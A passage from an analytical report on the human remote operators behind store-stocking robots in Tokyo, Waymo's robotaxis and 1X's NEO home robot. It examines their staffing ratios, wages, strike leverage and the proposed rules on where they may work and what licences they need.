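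Neither company has published how long a rescue takes or how many operators are on duty at noon and at three in the morning. Without those numbers, 21 is a better guide than 50 to how many people the system needs, because it comes from an actual payroll.

### From 300 stores to 16,500

The fleet seems to have grown little. The South China Morning Post reported in 2022 that FamilyMart, one of Japan's largest convenience-store chains, had begun installing the robots and planned to put them in 300 stores, with remote piloting as a fallback. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, still put the total at "over 300 robots" in *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*, which describes a joint project with Telexistence.

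A larger expansion may begin in January 2027, when FamilyMart will start offering its stores a newer robot, the TX Ghost, which can restock up to 1,800 drinks a day. The chain's press office said that only stores that want the robot will receive it, although some reports had said every store would get one, according to J-CAST ニュース's *ファミマで革新「作業時間を約7割削減」 飲料補充AIロボットいよいよ本格導入へ...全国の希望店舗で* (2026). FamilyMart says trials cut the time spent restocking drinks by about 70%.

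Cost could limit demand. A commenter quoted by Master Blaster claimed to own two FamilyMart franchises. The commenter thought that installing a robot cost 1.2 million yen (about $8,000) and that most stores made less than 100,000 yen a month in net profit. If both figures are right, installation would cost most stores more than a year's profit.

The rival chain 7-Eleven began a three-month trial of several robots at one Tokyo store in September 2025. The robots restocked drinks and cleaned floors and windows. 7-Eleven expected them to cut certain staff workloads by about 30%, according to Particle.news' *7-Eleven Japan Starts Three-Month In-Store Robot Trial in Tokyo*. Telexistence has separately announced a pilot of the TX Ghost at selected 7-Eleven stores in the city. Neither company appears to have published results.

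Even if every FamilyMart store had one robot, the number of operators would be modest. The chain has about 16,500 stores, according to FinWave Japan's *ファミリーマートが新型POSレジを全国約16,500店に導入、レジ業務1日2割削減へ* (2026). For comparison, suppose restocking drinks takes three hours a day in each store (an invented figure). Cutting that time by 70% would save shops the work of about 6,100 full-time employees.

| Robots per operator | Operators on duty | Operators employed | Full-time shop jobs saved per operator employed |
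|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 786 | 3,300 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 330 | 1,400 | 4.4 |

The figures in the last column are surprisingly low. An operator who watches 21 robots does not replace 21 shop workers, because each robot spends all day and night on a job that takes a person a few hours. Every post must also be filled around the clock. At today's staffing ratio, each operator would therefore save fewer than two full-time jobs in Japan, far too few for a few thousand operators to do the work of hundreds of thousands of people.

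At that ratio, the savings depend heavily on low wages. Astro's 60 operators cost at most $18,900 a month in pay, or $63 per robot. Tokyo's minimum wage in late 2025 was 1,226 yen an hour, or about $1,300 for a month of full-time work, so an operator in Manila earned at most about a quarter of that. If the robots improve and each operator can handle more of them, the wage gap will matter less and the number of operators will matter more. Telexistence expects this, since every rescue produces training data for the software and should make later rescues rarer.

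### Physical work across borders

The idea of running Tokyo's shops from abroad is older than Astro. An early publicity text from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government described a scenario in which robots staffed convenience stores while their operators sat in foreign countries. Workers in different time zones could keep the shops open all night. Manila is only an hour behind Tokyo, so operators there have to work at night to cover Tokyo's night hours.

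The economist Richard Baldwin predicted such jobs in *The Great Convergence* (2016). In his account, steam power made it cheap to move goods between countries and the internet made it cheap to move ideas, but moving people remained expensive. He expected video links and remote-controlled robots to lower that cost, so that a cleaner in Manila might tidy a hotel room in Oslo. In *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019), he called living in one country while working in another "telemigration".

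In Baldwin's prediction, a hotel cleaner in Manila would directly operate a robot in Oslo, so one job would move from Oslo to Manila. The shelf-stocking robots only partly fit this prediction, because software does most of the stocking. Some of the working hours lost in Japan move to the Philippines, and the rest disappear.

Mark Graham, a geographer at the Oxford Internet Institute who studies online work, argues that tasks once tied to a place can enter a worldwide labour market. Foreign workers used to have to travel to Tokyo to fill a fridge there. Once somebody in Manila can do part of that job remotely, somebody in Nairobi or Dhaka probably can too, and Astro's staff may have to compete with them. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, also has remote staff in the Philippines.

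Cross-border operation has been slower to spread to heavy machinery. BuilderX, which equips excavators for remote operation, has held a demonstration between Poland and Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres apart, but none of its customers yet employs operators in another country. An excavator needs continuous steering, so delay is a bigger problem than it is for a store robot that can pause over a fallen can. A mistake with an excavator could also kill somebody. And a quarry can protect its drivers from rockfalls by moving them to a nearby office.

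If they did, excavator operators would probably have more leverage than Astro's staff. Digging takes skill, which makes replacements harder to find, and a stopped excavator may leave a line of lorries with nothing to carry.

Remote operation can also keep work in Japan. Logic's *The Body Shop* describes a proposal by Michitaka Hirose, a professor in Tokyo, to let bedridden elderly people in Japan work through robots, with several sharing one job. The robotics pioneer Susumu Tachi suggested that parents at home, as well as workers overseas, could operate robots. At a café in Tokyo, disabled staff serve customers by robot, which shows that such jobs can work inside Japan, where the operators can vote. Astro's founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, presents offshoring as a way around Japan's caution about immigration.

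### What the operators could stop

A strike by the operators in Manila would cause only minor, gradual disruption in the Tokyo stores. Each robot would keep working until it met a problem it could not solve, such as a dropped can. A shop worker would then pick up the can, or go back to filling the fridge by hand, as staff in most Japanese stores still do. The shops would stay open, and customers might not notice the strike.

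The stoppage model from the previous section, which assumes that the robots save each store 2.1 hours of work a day, gives a rough idea of the cost. If all 300 robots stopped at once, the stores would need 630 extra hours of labour a day, which would cost about $5,000 at Tokyo's minimum wage. Even a national chain smaller than FamilyMart could absorb that.

But $5,000 a day comes to about $84 per striker, roughly six times what an operator earns in a day. Doubling every operator's wages would cost at most $18,900 a month, less than four days of such a strike. If the operators could hold out for a week, Telexistence might find it cheaper to pay them more. They may therefore have some leverage over their own wages, even though they have almost none over Japan.

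How much leverage the operators have depends on how quickly Astro could replace them. Nobody has published how long the training takes, but guiding an arm to a fallen can seems easier to learn than driving an excavator. Astro also has many possible recruits. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people, according to People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, and many of them are used to night shifts and foreign clients. If AI cuts call-centre jobs, more of them will be looking for work.

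There are no reports of a union at Astro. Business Day's *AI poses a threat to Filipino call centre workers* (2024) calls the wider outsourcing industry non-unionised and says its companies cut costs by replacing staff with cheaper new hires. An operator who organised a strike would have little protection against being replaced in this way. But 60 people who share an employer are few enough to organise without much formal structure, and Telexistence may find it hard to replace Astro at short notice because Astro's staff already know the robots. Telexistence's announcement of the 2027 expansion mentions remote operators but not where they will work, so it is unclear whether the Manila staff will gain from it.

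The operators cannot vote in Japan. Filipinos who moved there to stack shelves could not vote in national elections either, but they would be entitled to the Japanese minimum wage, could join a Japanese union and might eventually become citizens. Their neighbours and colleagues would also know them. The operators in Manila can press their own government for better labour laws, but Astro's client could respond by moving the work to a third country.

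### What Japanese shop workers lose

For now, Japanese shop workers no longer do one cold and tiring part of their job. They still run the tills, clean the shop and fill the stock shelves the robot depends on. If they refused to work, the store would close and the robot would soon have nothing to put out. FamilyMart and Telexistence say the time saved can go to serving customers, although an owner short of money could cut staff hours instead.

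The TX Ghost's digital stock shelf tracks where each product is and shows staff how many drinks to add. Telexistence presents this as replacing experience and intuition with data. The shelf should make the job easier to learn, but it also makes experienced workers easier to replace.

The best argument for the robots is that Japan does not have enough workers. Fortune (2026) reports that the working-age population is likely to shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades. A robot does not take anyone's job if no one is available to stock the fridge. It also spares the remaining staff some heavy lifting and creates work in the Philippines for people who might otherwise have to leave their families to work abroad. The pay of $250 to $315 a month is close to Manila's minimum wage for full-time work, but the job is indoors and some operators may learn skills that other robotics companies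 want.

But labor scarcity also gives Japanese shop workers marketplace bargaining power. "It's hard to find workers to do stacking," Villonco told Rest of World, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore*, and he added that anyone willing to do it would be expensive. An employer who can get the work done from Manila has less reason to raise wages in Tokyo.

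The shelf-stocking robots are too limited to weaken that position much. Even if every FamilyMart had them, they would do the work of only about 6,100 full-time employees on the invented figures above, against a shortfall of millions. Robots that could also run the till would matter far more. Telexistence has agreed to develop a humanoid called Astra with 7-Eleven, which has more than 20,000 stores in Japan, and the companies hope to introduce it in 2029 (Telexistence, 2025).

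That date may be ambitious. In tests AWS described in 2026, the best version of a new control model picked up the right coloured block in 45% of attempts in a simulator, and a version trained on recordings from Telexistence's real robot never succeeded in the simulator. Unreliable humanoids would need more remote help than the drink stockers do, so the first shops to use them at the till might initially employ more people in Manila, before later cutting the number. A strike by those operators could close a shop's tills, which Astro's present staff cannot do by striking. Japanese shop workers would no longer run the tills, so they would lose their own ability to close the shop.

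## Waymo's remote assistants and the rules on where they may work

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a fleet about ten times the size of the one in Tokyo's stores. A mistake by its remote staff can kill somebody. The staff became a political issue on 4 February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing that some of them worked overseas.

### What the assistants do

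Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the people who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, saying that those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while its own assistants do not monitor any particular car.

A Waymo remote assistant waits in a pool until a car needs help. When a situation is ambiguous, the driving software sends a question to a free assistant who has passed a test in that type of request. The assistant studies the scene, answers and goes back to the pool. The exchange takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, and the software keeps control of the car throughout. It can reject the answer, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before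 anybody replies.

In the easiest requests, the assistant checks whether the car is empty or clean. In harder ones, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle. In one example from Waymo, the car waited before taking the suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, talks to passengers and police, and arranges towing. Its members also have a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

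This is remote assistance rather than supervisory control, because the car requests help and nobody has to notice that it is in trouble. This avoids the lapses of attention that supervisors had in the drone experiments. But it works only if the software detects when the car needs help, since the car will not send a request if its software rates a wrong decision as highly certain.

### Whether this counts as driving

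Waymo says its assistants "provide guidance" and do not drive the cars. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this avoids the question. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he accepts that the assistants do not steer, but argues that a person who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and that a Waymo assistant did this before one reported mishap. Waymo calls the assistant's answer just "one additional input" to the software, but Koopman replies that the accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer.

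He suggests that a Waymo car temporarily drops from Level 4 to Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation when it requests help. A Level 4 car drives itself within set limits, while a Level 2 car needs a human driver to supervise it.

The industry's own definition of driving gives Koopman some support. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), a bill before Congress, uses the industry's definition of the driving task, which includes recognising and classifying objects and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and braking. An assistant who identifies a traffic signal or proposes a path seems to do some of this. Waymo can answer that the same industry standard distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. It also points out that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's guidelines.

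The two sides mostly agree about what the assistants do, so their dispute is partly about whether to call them drivers. That label has legal consequences, because governments can require drivers to hold a licence, limit their hours and prosecute them for mistakes.

A school bus case suggests that the assistants have more influence than Waymo's description implies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car illegally passed a bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The car could have rejected the answer, but the software usually sends a question because it cannot settle the matter itself, so it may have little basis for doing so. The ability to reject advice protects people best when following the advice would make the car hit something it can clearly detect.

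### Seventy people and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, including the Event Response Team. About half of its assistants worked in the United States, at centres in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo put its fleet at 3,000 vehicles on the same date, which is about 43 for each assistant on duty. Keeping 70 posts filled around the clock takes about 300 employees.

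The figure of 43 cars per assistant includes cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. Assuming they averaged 15 miles an hour, about 1,600 were moving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. That is close to the 21 store robots per operator in Tokyo.

Waymo's robotaxis replace far more work per remote employee than the store robots would. On the same assumption, human drivers would have needed about 267,000 hours a week to cover the distance, which is full-time work for about 6,700 people. Waymo therefore employed one assistant for every 23 drivers it would otherwise have needed, and counting the time drivers spend waiting for passengers would raise the number of drivers further. The store robots would save fewer than two full-time jobs per operator, whereas a robotaxi does a driver's whole job while it is on the road.

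At Waymo's ratio, 5,000 assistants could support a fleet that did the work of about 115,000 drivers, with no further improvement in the software. That is close to a few thousand operators doing what once took hundreds of thousands of workers.

Waymo says software improvements have materially reduced the number of requests per mile, so it expects that staffing will not have to grow as fast as the distance driven. The company has since expanded from six American cities to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), but it does not appear to have published a newer staffing figure.

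The 300 employees do not include the mechanics, electricians, cleaners, security guards and depot managers listed in Waymo's letter. The letter calls the remote assistants a relatively small part of the staff behind the fleet. The local support jobs reduce the net loss of work, but nobody outside the company can say by how much without a full headcount.

In August 2026, a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta said that Waymo was driving down their pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). The union has an obvious interest in saying so, but a fleet that competes for the same passengers could well lower drivers' pay before any of them loses a job.

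### What seven companies told Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions about their remote staff on 3 February 2026. His office published his findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven refused to say how often people intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and added that it would reveal little, because the software resolves most of its requests for help without an answer from a person. That is a fair point about the total number of requests, but Waymo could have published the number that people answered.

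Waymo's other figures do limit how much time its assistants could spend on each trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars complete more than 400,000 trips in that time. Even without breaks, the assistants could spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds per trip on average, so the cars plainly do most of the driving themselves. But the average doesn't show whether assistants make quick checks on many trips or carry out long rescues on a few, which would have different implications for safety.

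In its answers, Tesla disclosed the most direct form of control. Its staff can steer a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, which is teleoperation in the strict sense. Tesla says they do this only after every other kind of help has failed, and can take over only when the car is stationary or barely moving. Mary Cummings and her co-authors also consider a remote takeover suitable below 10 miles an hour.

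The companies also reported very different delays. The table gives the usual time for a signal to travel one way between the car and the remote worker.

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, staff in the Philippines | 250 |
| Motional | 300 from car to worker, 80 back |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds and Zoox's was 333, while Waymo supplied only medians, which don't show its longest delays. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance.

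Waymo was the only company of the seven with remote staff overseas. The longer delay is a weak argument against offshore assistants, though Markey treats it as a reason for concern. A car at 25 miles an hour travels just over a metre in the extra 100 milliseconds, and about 55 metres in the five seconds that a person might take to look at a scene and answer. Most of the delay is this thinking time, which is the same in Arizona as in Manila, so if an answer that is a few seconds old is dangerous, it is dangerous wherever the assistant works.

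Markey's objection about licences is stronger. Waymo's staff in the Philippines hold Philippine driving licences and do not need American ones. Waymo trains them in local road rules, but no American authority has tested their knowledge. Markey's office asks whether the assistant in the school-bus case had an American licence, since a foreign driver might not know the rule about stopping for school buses. The office does not answer the question, so the case is not evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes.

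In his February letters, which Capitol Releases quotes, he also warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". Waymo's assistants cannot steer, and the software can reject an unsafe path, so intruders could not easily turn the cars into weapons. But they might still stop traffic by leaving the cars' requests unanswered.

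### The San Francisco power cut

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested what happens when remote help runs short. At its height, it cut power to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

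Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes the software sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers, which added to the congestion.

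Waymo's account does not give the number of requests or the length of the waits. The 7,000 crossings alone do not look overwhelming. Spread evenly over ten hours, they come to about 12 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed confirmation, each of 70 staff would have received one request every six minutes. So the requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than usual to handle, or come repeatedly from cars that were already stuck.

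There are reasons to suspect all three. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the failure also disrupted mobile networks. This could have slowed every exchange. Some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford CIS, a university centre that studies technology and law, points out that the cars may then have to move in a particular order, which is difficult when assistants treat each one as a separate problem. The fan-out formula also assumes that each car can be handled separately, so it would overstate how many cars one person can help in a jam.

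Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. This seems right, because a company can limit the demand for help by taking cars off the road early. Zoox says it watches how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

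If a larger emergency left all 3,000 cars needing help at once, each of the 70 assistants would have about 43 requests, and at 30 seconds each the last car would wait more than 20 minutes. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

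Waymo responded with a software update. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported in January 2026 that it would give cars across the fleet more information about regional power cuts. If this lets cars cross more dark junctions without confirmation, it will shorten the queue, but it will also remove a human check and make the assistants less necessary.

Complaints continued after the update. Traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought more scrutiny, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). Later that month, California congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill for national standards to stop driverless cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

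### What a strike could stop

Judging by the power cut, if every assistant went on strike without warning, most cars would keep driving until they met a problem they could not solve, and some might then block the road. Waymo would probably recall the fleet, as it did in San Francisco. With notice of a strike, it could keep the cars in their depots, where they would not block traffic.

Either way, the company would lose its income. Suppose the average fare is $20 (an invented figure). Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips then bring in about $1.1 million a day, or nearly $4,000 for each of the 300 assistants. The equivalent figure for the store-robot operators was $84. The assistants have far more potential leverage over their employer than those operators did, because the cars have no human drivers who could take over.

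The assistants' actual leverage is probably much smaller, because they are unlikely to all stop work at once. When one of Waymo's four centres has an outage, the system automatically sends its work to another. The company designed this for technical failures and attacks, but it would work equally well against a strike at one site. A walkout in the Philippines would leave about 35 people on duty, who could serve a smaller fleet or answer more slowly. Staff in two countries, with different employers and very different wages, would find it hard to organise a joint strike.

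Waymo can also easily remove individual assistants. It logs every interaction, measures how quickly and correctly each assistant answers, and immediately suspends the certification of those who make mistakes until they have retrained. It manages the Philippine staff through contractors, whom it could replace. New recruits have to pass a test for each type of request, but they could start with simple requests.

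The Event Response Team has the most leverage. Nobody in the Philippines does its work, and Waymo could hardly keep driverless cars on the road without anyone to handle collisions. If the team's few dozen members stopped work, they might be able to shut down the whole service, at least until Waymo trained replacements.

A strike by the assistants would be an inconvenience for the public as long as buses and human taxi drivers remain. If robotaxis eventually push most of those drivers out of work, a strike could leave many people stranded, and the assistants would gain leverage that the drivers had lost.

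### Rules on location, licences and staffing

Politicians from both American parties have criticised the use of overseas assistants. Like Markey, the Republican congressman Buddy Carter has raised concerns, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). But the most detailed federal proposal on remote staff does not cover robotaxis.

That proposal is part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a transport bill that a House of Representatives committee approved 62 to 2 in May 2026. It applies to commercial trucks and buses that cross state lines. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes its main requirements. Remote staff would have to work in the United States, and remote drivers would need the qualifications and licence for a commercial vehicle. Time spent monitoring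 a driverless truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours. A committee that includes labour representatives would recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for. In June the bill still needed approval from the full House and the Senate.

The bill partly matches Koopman's view of the work. One of its categories is "remote assistants performing covered aspects of the dynamic driving task", so its drafters evidently believed that an assistant can do some of the driving.

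Its location rule requires remote staff to be "physically located within the United States or any territory of the United ...", as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs On A U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). This excludes staff in foreign countries, but a company could still use staff in Puerto Rico or Guam, whose residents cannot vote for president and have no voting member of Congress.

Markey's planned bill would cover robotaxis. On 31 March he promised to introduce it soon, with standards for latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The announcement did not say whether the bill would ban overseas work, what delay it would allow or how many cars one person could serve. In January he had introduced a separate bill, the AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report miles travelled, certain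 injuries and unplanned stoppages. The stoppage requirement would have forced Waymo to disclose how many cars stopped during the power cut.

The main House bill on driverless cars, the SELF DRIVE Act, contains less about people. It requires manufacturers to prepare a documented argument that their system is safe. Its definitions provide for someone in the driver's seat or the software itself to respond when the driving software fails, but not for a person elsewhere to do so. The bill would also prevent states from banning vehicles that meet its requirements. Smart Cities Dive reports that House members advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, and that the vote was close partly because they disagreed over state powers.

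Federal regulators could act without a new law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration planned to seek comments on updated guidance about remote assistance, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Markey has also asked the agency to investigate the companies' practices. Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but companies would not have to follow it.

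*Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that states are writing their own rules for driverless trucks amid public wariness and lawsuits. California already regulates the training of remote staff, and Zoox cites the state's requirements in its reply to Markey. The House truck bill would let federal regulators override some state rules.

Britain and Germany have paid more attention to remote driving. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended in 2023 that Britain ban remote driving from overseas until international agreements allow the authorities to enforce the law there. British police cannot easily question or prosecute a driver in another country. They would have the same difficulty with an overseas assistant who gives dangerous advice, but a ban on remote driving would not cover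 assistants unless the law adopted Koopman's definition.

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under an ordinance that sets a five-year trial period. Remote drivers need a driving licence. Because the work is teleoperation, the ordinance mainly changes where drivers sit rather than how many a company needs.

China has gone furthest in regulating the number of remote operators. According to a commentary that Human Progress reproduces, its regulators long required about one operator for every three robotaxis on the road, out of concern for both safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, but have since loosened the rule.

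These rules would have very different effects on employment. The table applies them to Waymo's fleet of February 2026, assuming the same speed as before.

| Arrangement | Employees | Of whom in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's actual staffing | 300 assistants | 150 |
| All assistants in the United States | 300 assistants | 300 |
| One assistant for every three moving cars, all in the United States | 2,200 assistants | 2,200 |
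| A human driver in every moving car | 6,700 drivers | 6,700 |

A rule on location alone would move about 150 jobs to the United States, or roughly 2% of the driving jobs the fleet replaces. Its larger effect would be on the assistants' bargaining power, because Waymo could no longer move their work to Manila during a dispute. A licence requirement would also make them slower to replace. But a commercial licence offers less protection than it seems to, since truck drivers who lose their jobs to automation already have one. Aurora has retrained some of its own commercial drivers as remote assistants.

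Regulators would gain more than either group of workers. They could inspect a centre in Arizona without another government's permission, compel its staff to give evidence and penalise a company for breaking the rules. This would make remote assistance safer and more accountable even if it created no jobs.

The public would benefit from that oversight, but its influence would come through elections and lawmakers, not from its labour. Only a limit on the number of vehicles per remote assistant would preserve much of the labour, but companies can argue that better software makes the limit unnecessary. Waymo's falling rate of requests per mile already supports that argument, and as the software improves, the extra staff will look more like a subsidy than a safety measure.

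## Home robots whose operators train the software

Waymo's staff mainly help cars finish their trips, but at 1X, improving the software is an explicit part of the operators' job. 1X, a robotics company that began in Norway and now builds robots in California, makes NEO, a humanoid home robot that is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. When NEO cannot do a chore, an operator can do it by controlling the robot remotely, and 1X uses the recording to train the software. Better teaching by the operators therefore lets 1X do without them sooner.

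### What NEO could do by late 2026

1X offered its NEO robot for $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). Customers ordered 10,000 in five days, according to the company's *NEO Factory* (2026), but an order required only a $200 deposit, so some buyers may cancel. In April 2026, 1X was giving its first factory-built robots to employees to test at home. It still promised to start customer deliveries that year, but warned that some buyers would wait longer. It does not appear to have announced a customer delivery since.

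At the launch, 1X promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights by itself from the first day. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives answering the door as an example of what the robot does autonomously and laundry as an example of a job for a human "Expert". But in 2026, OODA Loop relayed a report that 1X had not specified which functions would work without human help at launch.

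Demonstrations have relied heavily on people. When the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, the robot loaded a dishwasher, folded a sweater and fetched water, but a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset was controlling it from another room. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that every action presented as AI in the company's launch video was fully autonomous (Token Runner, *Who's Holding the Controller?*, 2026). He hoped to ship a mostly autonomous robot in 2026. In July 2026, 1X showed off new hands that could screw in a light bulb and pick grapes, but engineers had preprogrammed some movements or steered them remotely (钟, *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, 2026).

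For a chore that NEO does not know, the owner uses an app to book a time for an operator to connect. 1X says the operator, whom it calls an Expert, can "remotely supervise" the robot, but in the Journal's test an operator teleoperated it. Owners can also steer their robot themselves with a phone and a headset.

Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that an operator may connect only with the owner's permission and at the agreed time. A ring on the robot's head lights up during a session. The owner can have people blurred in the picture and can declare rooms off limits, although the robot cannot practise in a room the operator is barred from. Early buyers still have to accept that a 1X employee will see their home. Børnich says the company cannot improve the product without their data.

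The operators work on site in Palo Alto and San Carlos, near San Francisco. 1X's job advertisement *Robot Operator, Swing Shift* lists pay of $25 to $34 an hour and calls for a high school diploma. Recruits start in the company's laboratories and are expected to move on to customers' homes as the technology spreads. Senior operators earn $36 to $46 an hour, according to 1X. A junior operator earns as much in a day or two as the operators in Manila earn in a month.

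At those wages, 1X cannot afford to do much housework by remote control. A $499 monthly subscription would pay a junior operator for 15 to 20 hours, or roughly half an hour a day, with nothing left over for the robot. Hiring operators abroad would cost less, and housework is slow enough to tolerate some delay, but software that needs no operator would save more.

### From a chore to training data

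Training begins with a person doing the task through the robot. The operator sees through its cameras, and its arms and hands copy the operator's movements. According to *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a system of this kind records the camera images, the readings from touch sensors in the fingers, the state of each motor, and the commands that the operator's movements produced.

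Each moment of the recording pairs what the robot sensed with what the operator did next. In a method called imitation learning, engineers train a model on many thousands of these pairs. The model predicts the movement from the picture, and training adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the operator's actual movements. The robot can then run the model without an operator, feeding it live pictures and carrying out the movements it predicts.

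The robot's first attempts often go wrong because small errors accumulate. If it reaches slightly too far to the left, its camera shows a scene that no skilled operator ever produced, so its next prediction is worse. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and the robot has one chance in a thousand of slipping at each. If it can never recover, a slip ruins about 50 steps on average, and the robot gets an average of about five steps wrong per attempt. If it always recovers at once, that average falls to 0.1.

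Corrections teach the robot to recover from mistakes. A person watches it try a task, takes over when it goes wrong and steers it back. Engineers add recordings of these corrections to the training data and train the model again. The computer scientists Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell worked out the theory in 2011. When a model learns only from an expert's own performances, its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. They grow at most in proportion to the length if the expert also shows what to do in the situations the model gets into.

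Recordings of this sort are intervention data, and they are more useful for training the software than another recording of a flawless performance. The operators in Manila who recover dropped cans supply Telexistence with the same kind of data.

### How quickly the need for help can fall

Jianlan Luo and colleagues at Berkeley measured the effect of corrections directly in a study published in *Science Robotics* in 2025. Robot arms learned precise jobs such as pushing a memory module into a computer's circuit board and assembling parts of an IKEA shelf. The software practised by trial and error while a person watched and took over when necessary. People intervened often at first but hardly at all by the end. After one to two and a half hours of training on each job, the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots trained by imitation.

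This is impressive, but each robot learned only one job at a fixed workbench. A home has hundreds of jobs, and people have usually moved objects such as cups since the last time a job was done.

Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested how well robots cope with such changes. They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations, using hand-held grippers instead of teleoperated robots, and ran over 15,000 trials. Success rates in unfamiliar places rose steadily as the training data covered more places and objects, but further demonstrations in the same place soon added little. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time in unfamiliar places.

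If the same holds for NEO, the first few sessions in a new home are far more useful to 1X than the hundredth. Ten thousand scattered homes would then provide better training data than any laboratory, which helps explain why the company would sell an unfinished robot.

Robots can also learn from videos of people instead of from operators. Figure, a rival company, tested a humanoid in 30 homes that were new to it, counting an attempt as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Token Runner reports that the robot succeeded in 9% of attempts when its model started from scratch and in 56% when the model had first trained on videos of people. Both versions used the same training data for the specific tasks, so the improvement required no extra work by operators. However, a robot that fails 44% of the time still needs a lot of help.

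1X is pursuing a similar method, in which one model generates a short video of NEO doing a requested task and a second works out the movements that would reproduce the video (1X, 2026). After training on internet video, the first model needed only 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view and 70 hours of data from the robot. The second used 400 hours of robot data, some of it random movement. NEO tried each of several tasks 30 times and could do things absent from its own training data, such as ironing a shirt, but it struggled to pour cereal or draw a face. It pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts, or 45% when the system generated eight videos and used the best. The system was also slow, taking about 12 seconds to compute five seconds of movement.

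According to the company press release *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, published by AAP, progress in humanoids has long depended on how fast human operators could collect data. 1X now wants its robots to improve through their own experience instead. If this works, operators could lose their importance in training the robots well before the robots can work without their help.

### Humanoids on a building site

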